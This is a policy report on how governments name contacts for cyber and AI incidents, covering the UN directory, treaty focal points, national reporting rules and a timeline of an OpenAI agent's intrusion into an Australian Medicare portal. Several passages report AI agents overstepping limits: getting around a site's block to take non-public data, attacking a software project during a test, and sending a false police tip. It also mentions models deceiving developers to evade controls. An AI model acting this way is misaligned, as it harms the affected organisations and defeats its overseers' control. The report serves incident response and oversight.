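These figures include states whose listed contacts did not reply when tested. In the December 2024 ping test, at least one contact replied from 92 of the 112 listed states. That matches the number of states that had joined by the launch. Both states had a contact who replied in 23% of all pairs of UN member states, whereas both were listed in 34%. Every contact replied in only 46 states, and pairs among those states make up less than 6% of the total.

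The public totals do not break down members by region or income, so the only clues are what delegates say about their own countries. In July 2026, Botswana, Cuba, Germany, Italy and Serbia were among those who said they had named contacts. Several of the states that said they had not finished joining were in the Pacific. The Pacific Islands Forum, a regional body, asked for continued support for states "still completing their nominations", according to the United Nations transcript of 22 July. Governments that are neither listed nor present at these meetings do not appear in either source, and they may well be the poorest.

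If the states missing from the directory are mostly small, more than 65% of the world's people live in a listed country. But the unlisted countries tend to have the fewest other ways to get help.

### The countries where AI developers are

Some pairs matter more than others for AI incidents, which a simple count of pairs does not reflect, because most companies that build the most advanced models are in the United States and China. Although a victim can be anywhere, the logs and the power to stop the model will usually be in one of a few places.

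Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a company abroad. One directory has 150 member countries but not the developer's, while another has 60, including the developer's.

| | 150 members, without the developer's country | 60 members, with the developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UN members | 78% | 31% |
| Share of all pairs connected | 60% | 10% |
| Other countries that can reach the developer's government | 0 of 192 | 59 of 192 |

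The larger directory is better by both general measures but would not help with this incident, except perhaps in finding the owner of a rented server in a third country. The organiser of an AI contact directory should therefore care more about signing up the main host countries than about reaching a membership target.

Public records do not clearly show how committed the two main host countries, the United States and China, are to the UN directory. Neither delegation spoke in the two-day debate on it in July 2026. Dominioni found that 35 delegations, including China but not the United States, spoke at least ten times on confidence-building measures during the OEWG. A government can name a contact without speaking about the directory, and any government with a login can check whether these two have named one.

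### Why governments stay out

The most common explanation for not registering is a shortage of staff. Nauru's delegate said in July that the same officials there often handle cybersecurity, diplomacy and digital policy. Nauru had not yet registered but said it was committed to doing so. Tuvalu was still preparing to set up a national CERT, so it may have had no obvious office to list as a technical contact.

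Kiribati is the clearest case of a willing state that has struggled to join. Digital Watch records that Kiribati's delegate promised in December 2024 to submit the country's contact details. Nineteen months later, Kiribati praised the directory and said it was still finalising its participation. Emailing the details to UNODA is quick, so the delay probably comes from deciding which overworked official will answer the phone and who will cover when that person is travelling.

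Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs including leave. An on-call phone is much cheaper, but a small team still has to take turns covering nights.

Some governments may stay out of the directory because they know little about it. UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* (2025), an announcement of an event on increasing membership, lists lack of awareness and lack of capacity as possible reasons for not joining. In December 2024, Singapore's delegate said some states were unfamiliar with confidence-building measures in general.

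Being listed in the directory also creates work. Kiribati's delegate reminded others that every message draws on the small team defending the country's networks, and the Pacific Islands Forum asked states to use the directory "proportionately". In July, Germany described disproportionate use by a state it did not name, which kept sending Germany's technical contact identical requests even after the German agency had confirmed receipt and recommended bringing in a second authority. Such requests would be harder for an office of three people to handle than for Germany's cybersecurity agency.

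Russia complained in the same debate that some governments, especially those that accuse other states of cyberattacks, ignore its requests for political reasons. Neither country named the other, so it is unclear whether they were describing the same correspondence. Either way, a government deciding whether to join could conclude that the directory will involve it in other countries' disputes.

Worries about sovereignty are harder to connect to low membership. Dominioni names Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the states that warned in 2022 against using confidence-building measures to interfere in internal affairs. By July 2026, the Congolese delegate was welcoming the directory, and Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, wanted to link it to regional lists. Cuba still insists on sovereignty and voluntary measures, but it has named its contacts. These concerns seem to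 have affected the directory's rules more than its membership, although a state that stayed out because of them might not say so.

Other governments already have contacts they trust. The EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026) describes the directory as useful when other means are lacking and warns against duplicating existing networks. Tonga said that partners it already knew helped quickly when its health system was attacked. As Pleil points out, regional bodies often include neighbours on bad terms, so they can also connect rivals. Even so, Italy, Serbia and Albania have joined the UN directory while also having regional contacts through the OSCE. Having a regional list probably reduces how much states use the UN directory more than it discourages them from joining.

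Examples of the directory helping somebody would make it easier to persuade the remaining states. South Africa asked for examples in 2024, and Canada's delegate replied by pointing to a paper on regional directories. In July 2026, South Africa was still encouraging states to share success stories. The Dominican Republic's delegate acknowledged the limits of these measures. The delegate said that direct technical cooperation between countries was what mattered in a ransomware crisis in the region, although earlier confidence-building had made that cooperation easier.

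### What organisers have tried

The OEWG worked mainly by agreeing on the easy parts first. Some states suggested ping tests and exercises at its earliest sessions, but most delegations did not support them. Dominioni finds that similar proposals gained more support later, once states could present them as ways of making an existing directory work. This approach also let governments join before they had settled every procedure. Singapore still favours starting with flexible use and adding more standards and templates later.

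UNODA then turned to training, on a small budget. According to Digital Watch, UNODA hoped in May 2024 to have an online tutorial called "POC 101" ready by August and was looking for states to fund further courses. UNODA had also asked governments what contacts would need to do their job. Seventeen replied, but Sudan was the only African country among them, so the training plans drew on little advice from a region with many potential members.

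Russia paid for UNIDIR events about the directory in February and October 2025 and supported seminars for developing countries that year. In March 2026 it promised to keep helping partners short of staff and resources, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). NAIIS, a Russian association that favours binding rules, reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that Russia has also proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries. The money is welcome, but some governments may be wary of joining a scheme so closely associated with Russia, and having more donors would help reduce that concern.

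Fellowships help officials attend the talks in New York. The best known is the Women in Cyber Fellowship, which several governments fund. Albania's delegate credited support from the Netherlands, Germany and previously the United States for the country's presence since 2022, and said that taking part had improved its understanding of the subject. Albania has since joined the directory, though it might have joined anyway. An official who has attended the debates is well placed to explain to a ministry why it should name a point of contact.

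Distance is a smaller obstacle, and organisers could remove it cheaply. Pacific governments have asked for online access to meetings and for meeting times that are not always in the middle of their night.

*Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes tabletop exercises that UNIDIR ran in eight Asia-Pacific countries to test cyber crisis plans and clarify who does what. A government that has worked through its roles in this way will probably find it easier to decide whom to name in its directory entry. UNODA also briefed states on the directory in June 2026, and Canada supported a second simulation exercise for that autumn.

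Much of this activity took place after February 2025, when growth had already slowed to one new member every two months or so. The programmes may still have helped, because the easiest states to recruit had already joined and there might have been fewer than nine newcomers without them. But Kiribati's problem is finding the people, which a general seminar does not solve. Several small states could share one regional duty desk, whose staff would take calls at night and wake the right official. Apart from Australia and New Zealand, 13 Pacific Islands Forum members belong to the UN. They would need about 65 people in total to each staff a desk around the clock, while a shared desk would need five. Its staff could pass on only the caller's details, so that no country had to reveal an incident to its neighbours.

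### Where naming a contact is a legal duty

Public health has the strictest system. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on outbreaks and other health emergencies, every country must designate a National Focal Point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. If WHO asks about a suspected outbreak, the country has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. The regulations had 196 parties in 2025, including every UN member.

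The WHO regulations reached everyone partly because of an unusual rule in WHO's constitution, which makes such regulations binding on all members except those that formally reject them within a set period. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by them, whereas it would remain outside the UN directory or an ordinary treaty.

Having a focal point in every country has not guaranteed good answers. In 2011, a committee reviewing the response to the 2009 flu pandemic found that many focal points lacked the authority to send WHO information in time. Packer and colleagues surveyed the focal points in late 2019 with WHO's help, and 121 of 196 responded. Most knew how to report an emergency, but they described uncooperative ministries, poor communication systems and, again, too little authority. The 62% response rate does not measure how focal points would behave in an emergency, because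 a 56-question survey is easier to ignore than an outbreak.

A few weeks later, on 1 January 2020, WHO asked China about a real event, a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. According to WHO's timeline, Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline. The rule gave WHO a clear right to ask and set a deadline for the reply, but WHO had no means of enforcing it.

Police have a similar arrangement under the Convention on Cybercrime, also called the Budapest Convention. Each party must designate a contact who is available at all times and must provide trained and equipped staff. The contact gives technical advice, helps locate suspects and arranges for companies to preserve data before it disappears. About 80 countries are parties, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China, Russia or India.

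The evidence on this network is mixed and rather old. In 2014, the treaty's own committee found that formal requests for evidence typically took six to 24 months. Courts and justice ministries caused most of the delay, so the finding is not a fair test of whether the contacts respond. It does show that even when a contact acts overnight, the institutions they depend on may take a year.

The newer UN cybercrime convention also requires a contact who is always available, and its secretariat must keep a register of contacts and circulate it every year. Qazinform's *Tajikistan signs UN Convention Against Cybercrime in New York* (2026) reports 75 signatories, with signing open until 31 December 2026. Signing does not oblige a country to name a contact, because the convention binds only countries that ratify it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Digital Watch's account of the March 2026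 session mentions two ratifications, by Russia and Qatar, so there is no useful record yet of whether the contacts answer.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not require its members to name a contact, but they agreed at a conference in 2006 to ask one another to do so. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *National Contact Points Database* now lists contacts for 169 countries, close to nine in ten of the treaty's parties.

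| System | Why countries name a contact | Countries | Share of UN pairs it could connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Binding unless a country opts out | 196 | 100% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Request by the treaty's members | 169 | About three quarters |
| Global POC Directory | Voluntary nomination | 125 | 42% |
| Budapest Convention | Duty on countries that join the treaty | About 80 | About 17% |
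| UN cybercrime convention | Duty on countries that ratify | 75 signatories | 15% if all ratify |

The police networks are smaller than the voluntary directory. A government that does not want a legal duty under an ordinary treaty can refuse to join the treaty, and these two treaties require much more than naming a contact. The biological weapons contacts show that a request can eventually bring in nearly every government, though this one has had about 20 years to do so. These contacts also do mostly routine work, so an official can take on the role without being on call at night.

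### Voluntary or compulsory

The argument for keeping the UN directory voluntary starts from the OEWG's consensus rule, which allowed any single state to block the project. Both China and the United States had early reservations, and Dominioni credits the step-by-step approach with making a compromise possible. We can't know whether states would have agreed to a compulsory directory, but there is clear opposition to one. Germany wants confidence-building measures to avoid "the field of expectations, or even obligations". In the separate debate on international law, the United States refused to support language suggesting that states need new binding obligations in cyberspace.

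Even some governments that want binding cyber rules want confidence-building measures such as points-of-contact directories to remain voluntary. Cuba called for binding rules in July and then said the voluntary nature of these measures must prevail.

Timing also partly favours the voluntary approach. States agreed to create the directory in August 2022, and 21 months later it had 92 members. Formal negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention began in February 2022 and the General Assembly adopted the text at the end of 2024, but in March 2026 the convention's network of contacts was still largely unimplemented. However, the UN had been discussing voluntary contacts since 2013, so leaving out legal duties did not produce a quick agreement.

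One fair criticism of a voluntary directory is that it leaves out the countries that most need it. Rich countries already have embassies, allies and CSIRTs that know one another. Nauru, whose delegate said a small state's first question in a serious incident is "who do we call?", was not yet in the directory.

Mandatory participation would not have helped Nauru much, because Nauru and Kiribati both want to join and a legal duty would not give either country another official. A duty might help indirectly, since a ministry can use a treaty obligation to justify a new post and donors may be readier to fund one. Without that funding, states would probably do what Russia's delegate described and list organisations or individuals who have no authority to cooperate and cannot be available at all times. The Dominican Republic gave a similar warning about contacts who exist only on paper.

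A duty to join would be more useful for bringing in capable governments that stay out because joining is inconvenient. It could also set a deadline for replies, which the UN directory has only for its ping tests. The health regulations suggest that a deadline makes late replies easier to criticise but does not prevent them. A government could also acknowledge a rival's message within 24 hours and then do nothing about it.

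On this evidence, voluntary participation was probably necessary to create the UN directory, and it explains only part of the gap in membership. Funding for staff would help small states that want to join more than a change in the rules would. It is harder to know what would persuade the other states to join, since few have publicly given their reasons for staying out.

UNODA could improve coverage without a treaty by giving each of the 68 missing states a default entry with the telephone number of its mission in New York, until the state names a better contact. This would borrow the most effective feature of the health regulations, which include governments unless they opt out. Some states would object, although these numbers are already public. These contacts would be slow to respond in an emergency, so UNODA should mark the default entries clearly and not count them as members.

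UNODA could also publish how each state's contacts perform in ping tests, as the Dominican Republic has suggested. Publicity can put some pressure on governments where there is no legal penalty, but it could also embarrass small states into leaving. It would therefore be safer to start by publishing results only for governments that agree.

A smaller agreement on AI incidents, among only the governments that host the main developers, could achieve a good deal. Each government could promise to keep a staffed contact for AI incidents and to accept calls from any country, including those not in the directory. This would need a handful of signatures rather than 193. Callers from unlisted countries would still have to prove who they were, perhaps through their embassy, which would take time. But if a company's model broke into a hospital in Kiribati, Kiribati could reach the company's host government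 even if it had not yet found anyone to list as its own contact.

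## Which government offices receive reports of AI incidents

A government that agrees to keep a contact for AI incidents must decide which office that will be. In most governments in late 2026, several offices each receive some of the relevant reports, but no office receives all of them. The table gives the rules for AI developers or, where a country has none, its closest rules on cyber incidents and personal data.

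| Jurisdiction | Receiving office | Trigger | Deadline | Telling other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk AI systems | Regulator in the country where the incident happened | Serious harm linked to the system | 15 days at most | Must inform the Commission, and other EU states of measures it takes |
| EU: the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | May share with non-EU regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
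| California | Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | May tell the US federal government |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The state, which has an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours | No duty |
| US federal government | Centres at two agencies, until a new process is ready | An agent's serious uninstructed actions, and near misses | None | Not yet settled |
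| United Kingdom | Sector and data regulators | Disruption of essential services, or a data breach | 72 hours | At the offices' discretion |
| Japan | Data protection regulator | Data breach | About 3 to 5 days for a first report | At the office's discretion |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Cyber incident at critical infrastructure | 12 or 72 hours | At the office's discretion |
| China | Sector regulators, police and cyberspace offices | Cybersecurity incident above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours | No published duty |

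The only duties to tell other countries appear to be those inside the EU.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to market surveillance authorities, regulators that check products already on sale. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reaches that figure by including the regulators the Act involves for 38 product categories, data protection, finance and other fields. An official in Lisbon with a question about a Polish hospital's software could not be expected to know which authority to contact.

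Each EU member state must choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, states had to publish contact details by 2 August 2025, and the Commission must publish a list of the contacts. In April 2026, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had entries for eight of the 27 states, and three of those choices still needed final adoption. Italy had picked its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre and Lithuania its communications regulator. Spain's provisional choice was a specialist AI agency.

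By November, 16 EU states still had not properly designated an authority, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had none, and the other ten had made only a provisional choice. So 15 months after a legal deadline, 11 states, or 41%, had finished. The voluntary UN directory had contacts from 65% of its possible members after about two years. The comparison is a little unfair, because an EU government usually has to pass a law giving the authority its powers, while a UN member only has to send an email. Still, it is further evidence that a legal duty to name a contact doesn't make states name one on time. The Commission can take late states to court, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start proceedings.

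Germany's contact is at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications and other networks. The agency's *Single Point of Contact* describes an office that collects email addresses and named contacts from every German authority with a role under the Act, and deals with the Commission and the contacts in other member states. The public contact detail is an email address, and the description of the office's role doesn't mention callers from outside the EU. The Act requires authorities to have enough expert staff "permanently available", which most likely means permanent employees rather than round-the-clock staffing.

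Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the copy of the article published by the consultancy DATUREX.

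Few such reports are likely soon. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the new dates for high-risk systems are December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Commission published a form and draft guidance for these reports in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the draft leaves out the separate duty on general-purpose models, although some companies will have both duties.

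The separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models matters more for rogue agents. These developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also has a template for these reports, and that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may follow to show compliance, does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the code with Chinese rules, explains that companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for other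 serious harms.

The AI Office follows up on the reports it receives. It judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face breach insufficient, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. The office's technical capacity is modest. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), though a panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

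The office has opened other channels for the public. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a complaints form, an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers, and a route for companies that build products on someone else's model. None of these suits a foreign CSIRT responding to an attack. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where they have a confidentiality arrangement. These take time to negotiate, so the Commission would need to conclude them before an incident.

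### The United States

California's SB 53 defines four critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

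Most of these require somebody to have been hurt, which helps explain why California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable. The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The law does not mention foreign governments, so a warning for Germany would presumably have to go through the federal government.

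New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027 and require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But Fischer and Presta find that the laws define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California's, and that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would have covered most of the 2026 break-ins.

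No federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. In early October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for AI, told developers to report them anyway. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* describes the task force's position that reporting is a national security duty, but mentions no penalty for failing to report and no way to check compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

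The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of reporting and response. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael is to develop "protocols and mechanisms for labs to provide early warnings and systemized notifications" about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

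It is unclear whether the new process will be mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force's leader, Jay Clayton, is considering mandatory reporting. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Neither account mentions a phone number that a foreign government could call. Michael could still add one, and early 2027 would be a good time for other governments to ask for it.

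The day after the meeting, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They are also asked to share details of AI-specific incidents and near misses with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the latest name for the American AI safety institute, and with a security centre at the National Security Agency.

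A developer that follows all this advice could soon be writing to four federal offices and the states about one event. The Justice Department has another task force, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will also try to keep different prosecutors' investigations from interfering with each other.

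A reporting deadline also can't make up for slow detection. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A rule giving the company 24 hours from discovery would have shortened the delay of more than two months by perhaps a week or two.

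### The United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and China

The UK appears to have no general duty to report AI incidents. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to tell their regulator about a serious disruption within 72 hours, and organisations have the same time to report certain breaches of personal data. Victims of cyber incidents can answer a few questions on a government web page to find out which offices to notify. The AI Security Institute works with developers by agreement and cannot require them to report incidents, but it is one of the offices better equipped to understand an AI incident. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

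Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no penalties or deadline for reporting incidents. Organisations report personal data breaches to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which expects a first report within about three to five days. JPCERT/CC, a response team, coordinates with teams abroad on technical problems. The Japan AI Safety Institute has published a framework for judging how well an organisation can handle an AI incident. The framework is based on the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and covers whether staff can observe what a system is doing and contain it. In slides from May 2026, the institute also argued for assessing readiness during operation as well as testing models before release. This guidance does not make the institute an office that receives reports.

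Australia plans the largest change. On 10 November 2026, the government said it would legislate to require AI developers to notify it rapidly of incidents. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the duty and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement gave no start date, deadline or threshold. On the same day, a review of OpenAI's intrusion into a health statistics portal made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. For now, the firmest duty is on operators of critical infrastructure, who have 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on their services and 72 hours to report a lesser one.

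China has the shortest deadlines. Its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious incident to their sector's regulator and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to report one to the provincial cyberspace office. A national hotline, 12387, also takes reports.

Zhang and colleagues describe additional Chinese guidance for AI. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the hazards that authorities should monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that divide incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Most of China's current measures, however, deal with harmful content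 and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. A foreign CSIRT can try contacting its Chinese counterpart, CNCERT, which helped write the country's broader AI safety framework.

### One break-in, several offices

If a Californian developer's AI agent broke into a large German hospital during testing and copied patient records, the hospital and the developer would each have to file reports.

| What the event counts as | Who reports it | To whom | Deadline |
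|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | Hospital | Germany's federal cybersecurity office | 24 hours for an early warning |
| Breach of personal data | Hospital | A data protection authority | 72 hours |
| AI incident in the EU | Developer | AI Office in Brussels | Five days under the code, if it is a serious breach |
| AI incident in the US | Developer | CAISSI and the National Security Agency's centre | Voluntary |
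| Possible crime | Either | German police or the FBI | None |

The hospital's evidence and the developer's go to different offices in different cities, and it isn't clear who is responsible for combining them. California might receive no report, because nobody has died or been injured, and Germany's AI contact might hear of the incident only from Brussels.

The offices also have different duties to notify others. When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, EU cybersecurity rules require a national office to inform the other affected states without undue delay. A German official who files the event only as an AI matter could therefore miss the quickest official way to alert a second hospital in Austria.

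The American guidance tries to separate cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. In a control incident, the AI system has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that one event can be both. It also explains that if the agent followed instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

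This is a sensible way to sort cases after an investigation, but it works poorly for routing them on the first night, when nobody at the hospital can tell whether the agent acted on its own, followed a planted instruction or belongs to a criminal. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the US standards agency is considering splitting its response guide into one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse and malfunction. If the agency splits the guide, responders will need instructions for cases where the cause is still unknown.

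Criminal law adds more uncertainty. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to apply when no person chose the target. Clayton, however, has said of companies whose products hack others, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A developer that expects to be held responsible may want its lawyers to approve every sentence it sends. Hoefer similarly notes that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when.

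Regulated industries also have their own channels. EU financial firms report major ICT incidents under separate rules, and the law firm A&O Shearman says the draft guidance requires an additional AI Act report from them only where fundamental rights are involved. An example is an AI system that discriminates in granting loans. This saves banks from reporting everything twice, but an AI authority may not see some failures in finance unless the financial regulator forwards the reports.

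### Three ways to route a report

One remedy is a single national office that takes every report and passes it to whoever should act. The EU's single points of contact are a limited version of this. Such an office would especially help foreigners, who would need only one number per country. It could also keep a hospital's and a developer's reports of the same incident under one reference.

The extra step is worthwhile if callers would otherwise guess wrong often enough. Suppose a foreign caller picks the wrong office 40% of the time, and a wrong office takes six hours to pass a message on. Calling directly then delays the message by 2.4 hours on average. A front door that forwards every message within one hour is faster on average, though it slows down callers who would have guessed right. With these delays, it saves time if callers guess wrong more than one time in six. That seems likely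 given the variety on the Commission's list, but the front door would lose this advantage if its staff read email only during office hours.

Another remedy is to send all AI incident reports to the national CSIRT by default. Many CSIRTs already have a duty officer, encryption keys and established contacts abroad, and most of the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were break-ins, which CSIRTs routinely handle.

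Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues against handling every AI incident as a cyber incident. Australia's crisis arrangements define a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these, so handling it as a cyber incident would put the wrong minister in charge and involve the wrong people. This is a good argument against letting a CSIRT run the response to every AI incident, but it is less persuasive against letting one receive the reports, because a duty officer can alert a biosecurity official without knowing any biology.

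The last option is to name an AI safety institute as the technical contact. Its staff may have tested the model in question and probably know people at the developer. An institute that doesn't prosecute may also get more candid answers from companies, but only if the law limits how other offices can use those answers. GovAI recommends piloting such protections, while Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement did not include limits on using what companies disclose.

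But institutes are mostly small research bodies. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and that officials have recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which might make foreign governments wonder how freely it can speak. An institute can also be a party to an incident, as the UK's was when a Claude model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. In such a case, another office has to receive the report.

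For most countries, the best arrangement would probably combine these options. The CSIRT's duty desk would receive reports at all hours, with an AI specialist on call and a written list of which office leads on each kind of incident. Deepfakes would go to a media or data regulator, and weapons cases to the security services. Germany's AI contact already collects much of the information for such a list. Countries with an AI safety institute could use it for the specialist role, and Australia plans a similar role for its own institute.

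This would cost little where a CSIRT already works nights. Its main weakness is that a busy cyber team may give unfamiliar AI reports low priority. A government could guard against this by letting the AI specialist see every report that mentions an AI system, including those the duty officer has closed.

### A minimum specification for a national AI contact

A government can use the following specification for whichever office it chooses. The right-hand column lists possible ways for a directory manager or another government to check that the contact meets it.

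| Requirement | Minimum | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | A person answers the telephone at any time. An email address alone is not enough | An unannounced call at night |
| Authority | The duty officer can acknowledge a message, alert other national offices, ask a developer to preserve logs or suspend an agent, and warn a foreign contact, all without waiting for approval | Ask the officer to name a step that needs a superior's consent, and who gives it |
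| Technical backing | Somebody who can read an AI agent's logs joins within an hour | Send a short sample log and ask what the agent did |
| Secure channel | The directory entry gives an encryption key and a separate number for call-backs | Exchange an encrypted test message |
| Deputy | A second official has the same powers, logins and keys, and is never away at the same time | Address a test to the deputy only |

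Authority will probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because it may involve changing the law. California's office could be fully staffed and still lack clear authority to share what it knows with another country. Lawmakers could let the contact share a short list of facts immediately, such as the system's name, the addresses it is using and how to stop it. Sharing trade secrets or victims' names could still require a formal decision.

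The specification requires only the power to ask a developer to suspend an agent, not the power to order it, because few governments have given any office the power to order a suspension, and a developer that has just learned its agent is inside a hospital's systems will usually want to stop it. The contact still needs to know which office could issue an order if the developer refuses, and whether that office is open at weekends.

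The contact should also be a permanent office. Michael may design a good reporting process for the United States, but the task force behind it lasts 120 days, and foreign governments will need a number that still works after that.

A small country may have nobody who can read an AI agent's logs. It could arrange in advance to borrow a specialist from a university or a larger neighbour's institute, much as Pacific states could share a duty desk. The agreement should state whether the specialist may see patients' or citizens' data, because deciding this during an incident could take up most of the first night.

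## The contacts AI developers need

A national AI contact who answers at any hour is little help if a developer writes to a different address or waits a month to write. OpenAI did both in 2026 after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers used one of the agency's older websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The OpenAI agent came to the site during an internal test in which it had to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When the Medicare site blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and retrieved both public and non-public data.

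At a senator's request, the government tabled in parliament on 23 November almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The dates below are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
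|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
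| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

Information Age's first report on the breach gives the date for the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the briefing.

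OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, or slightly less if it found the breach before 12 August. It took another 29 days to write to Services Australia, and the news then took nine days to get from the mailbox to senior officials.

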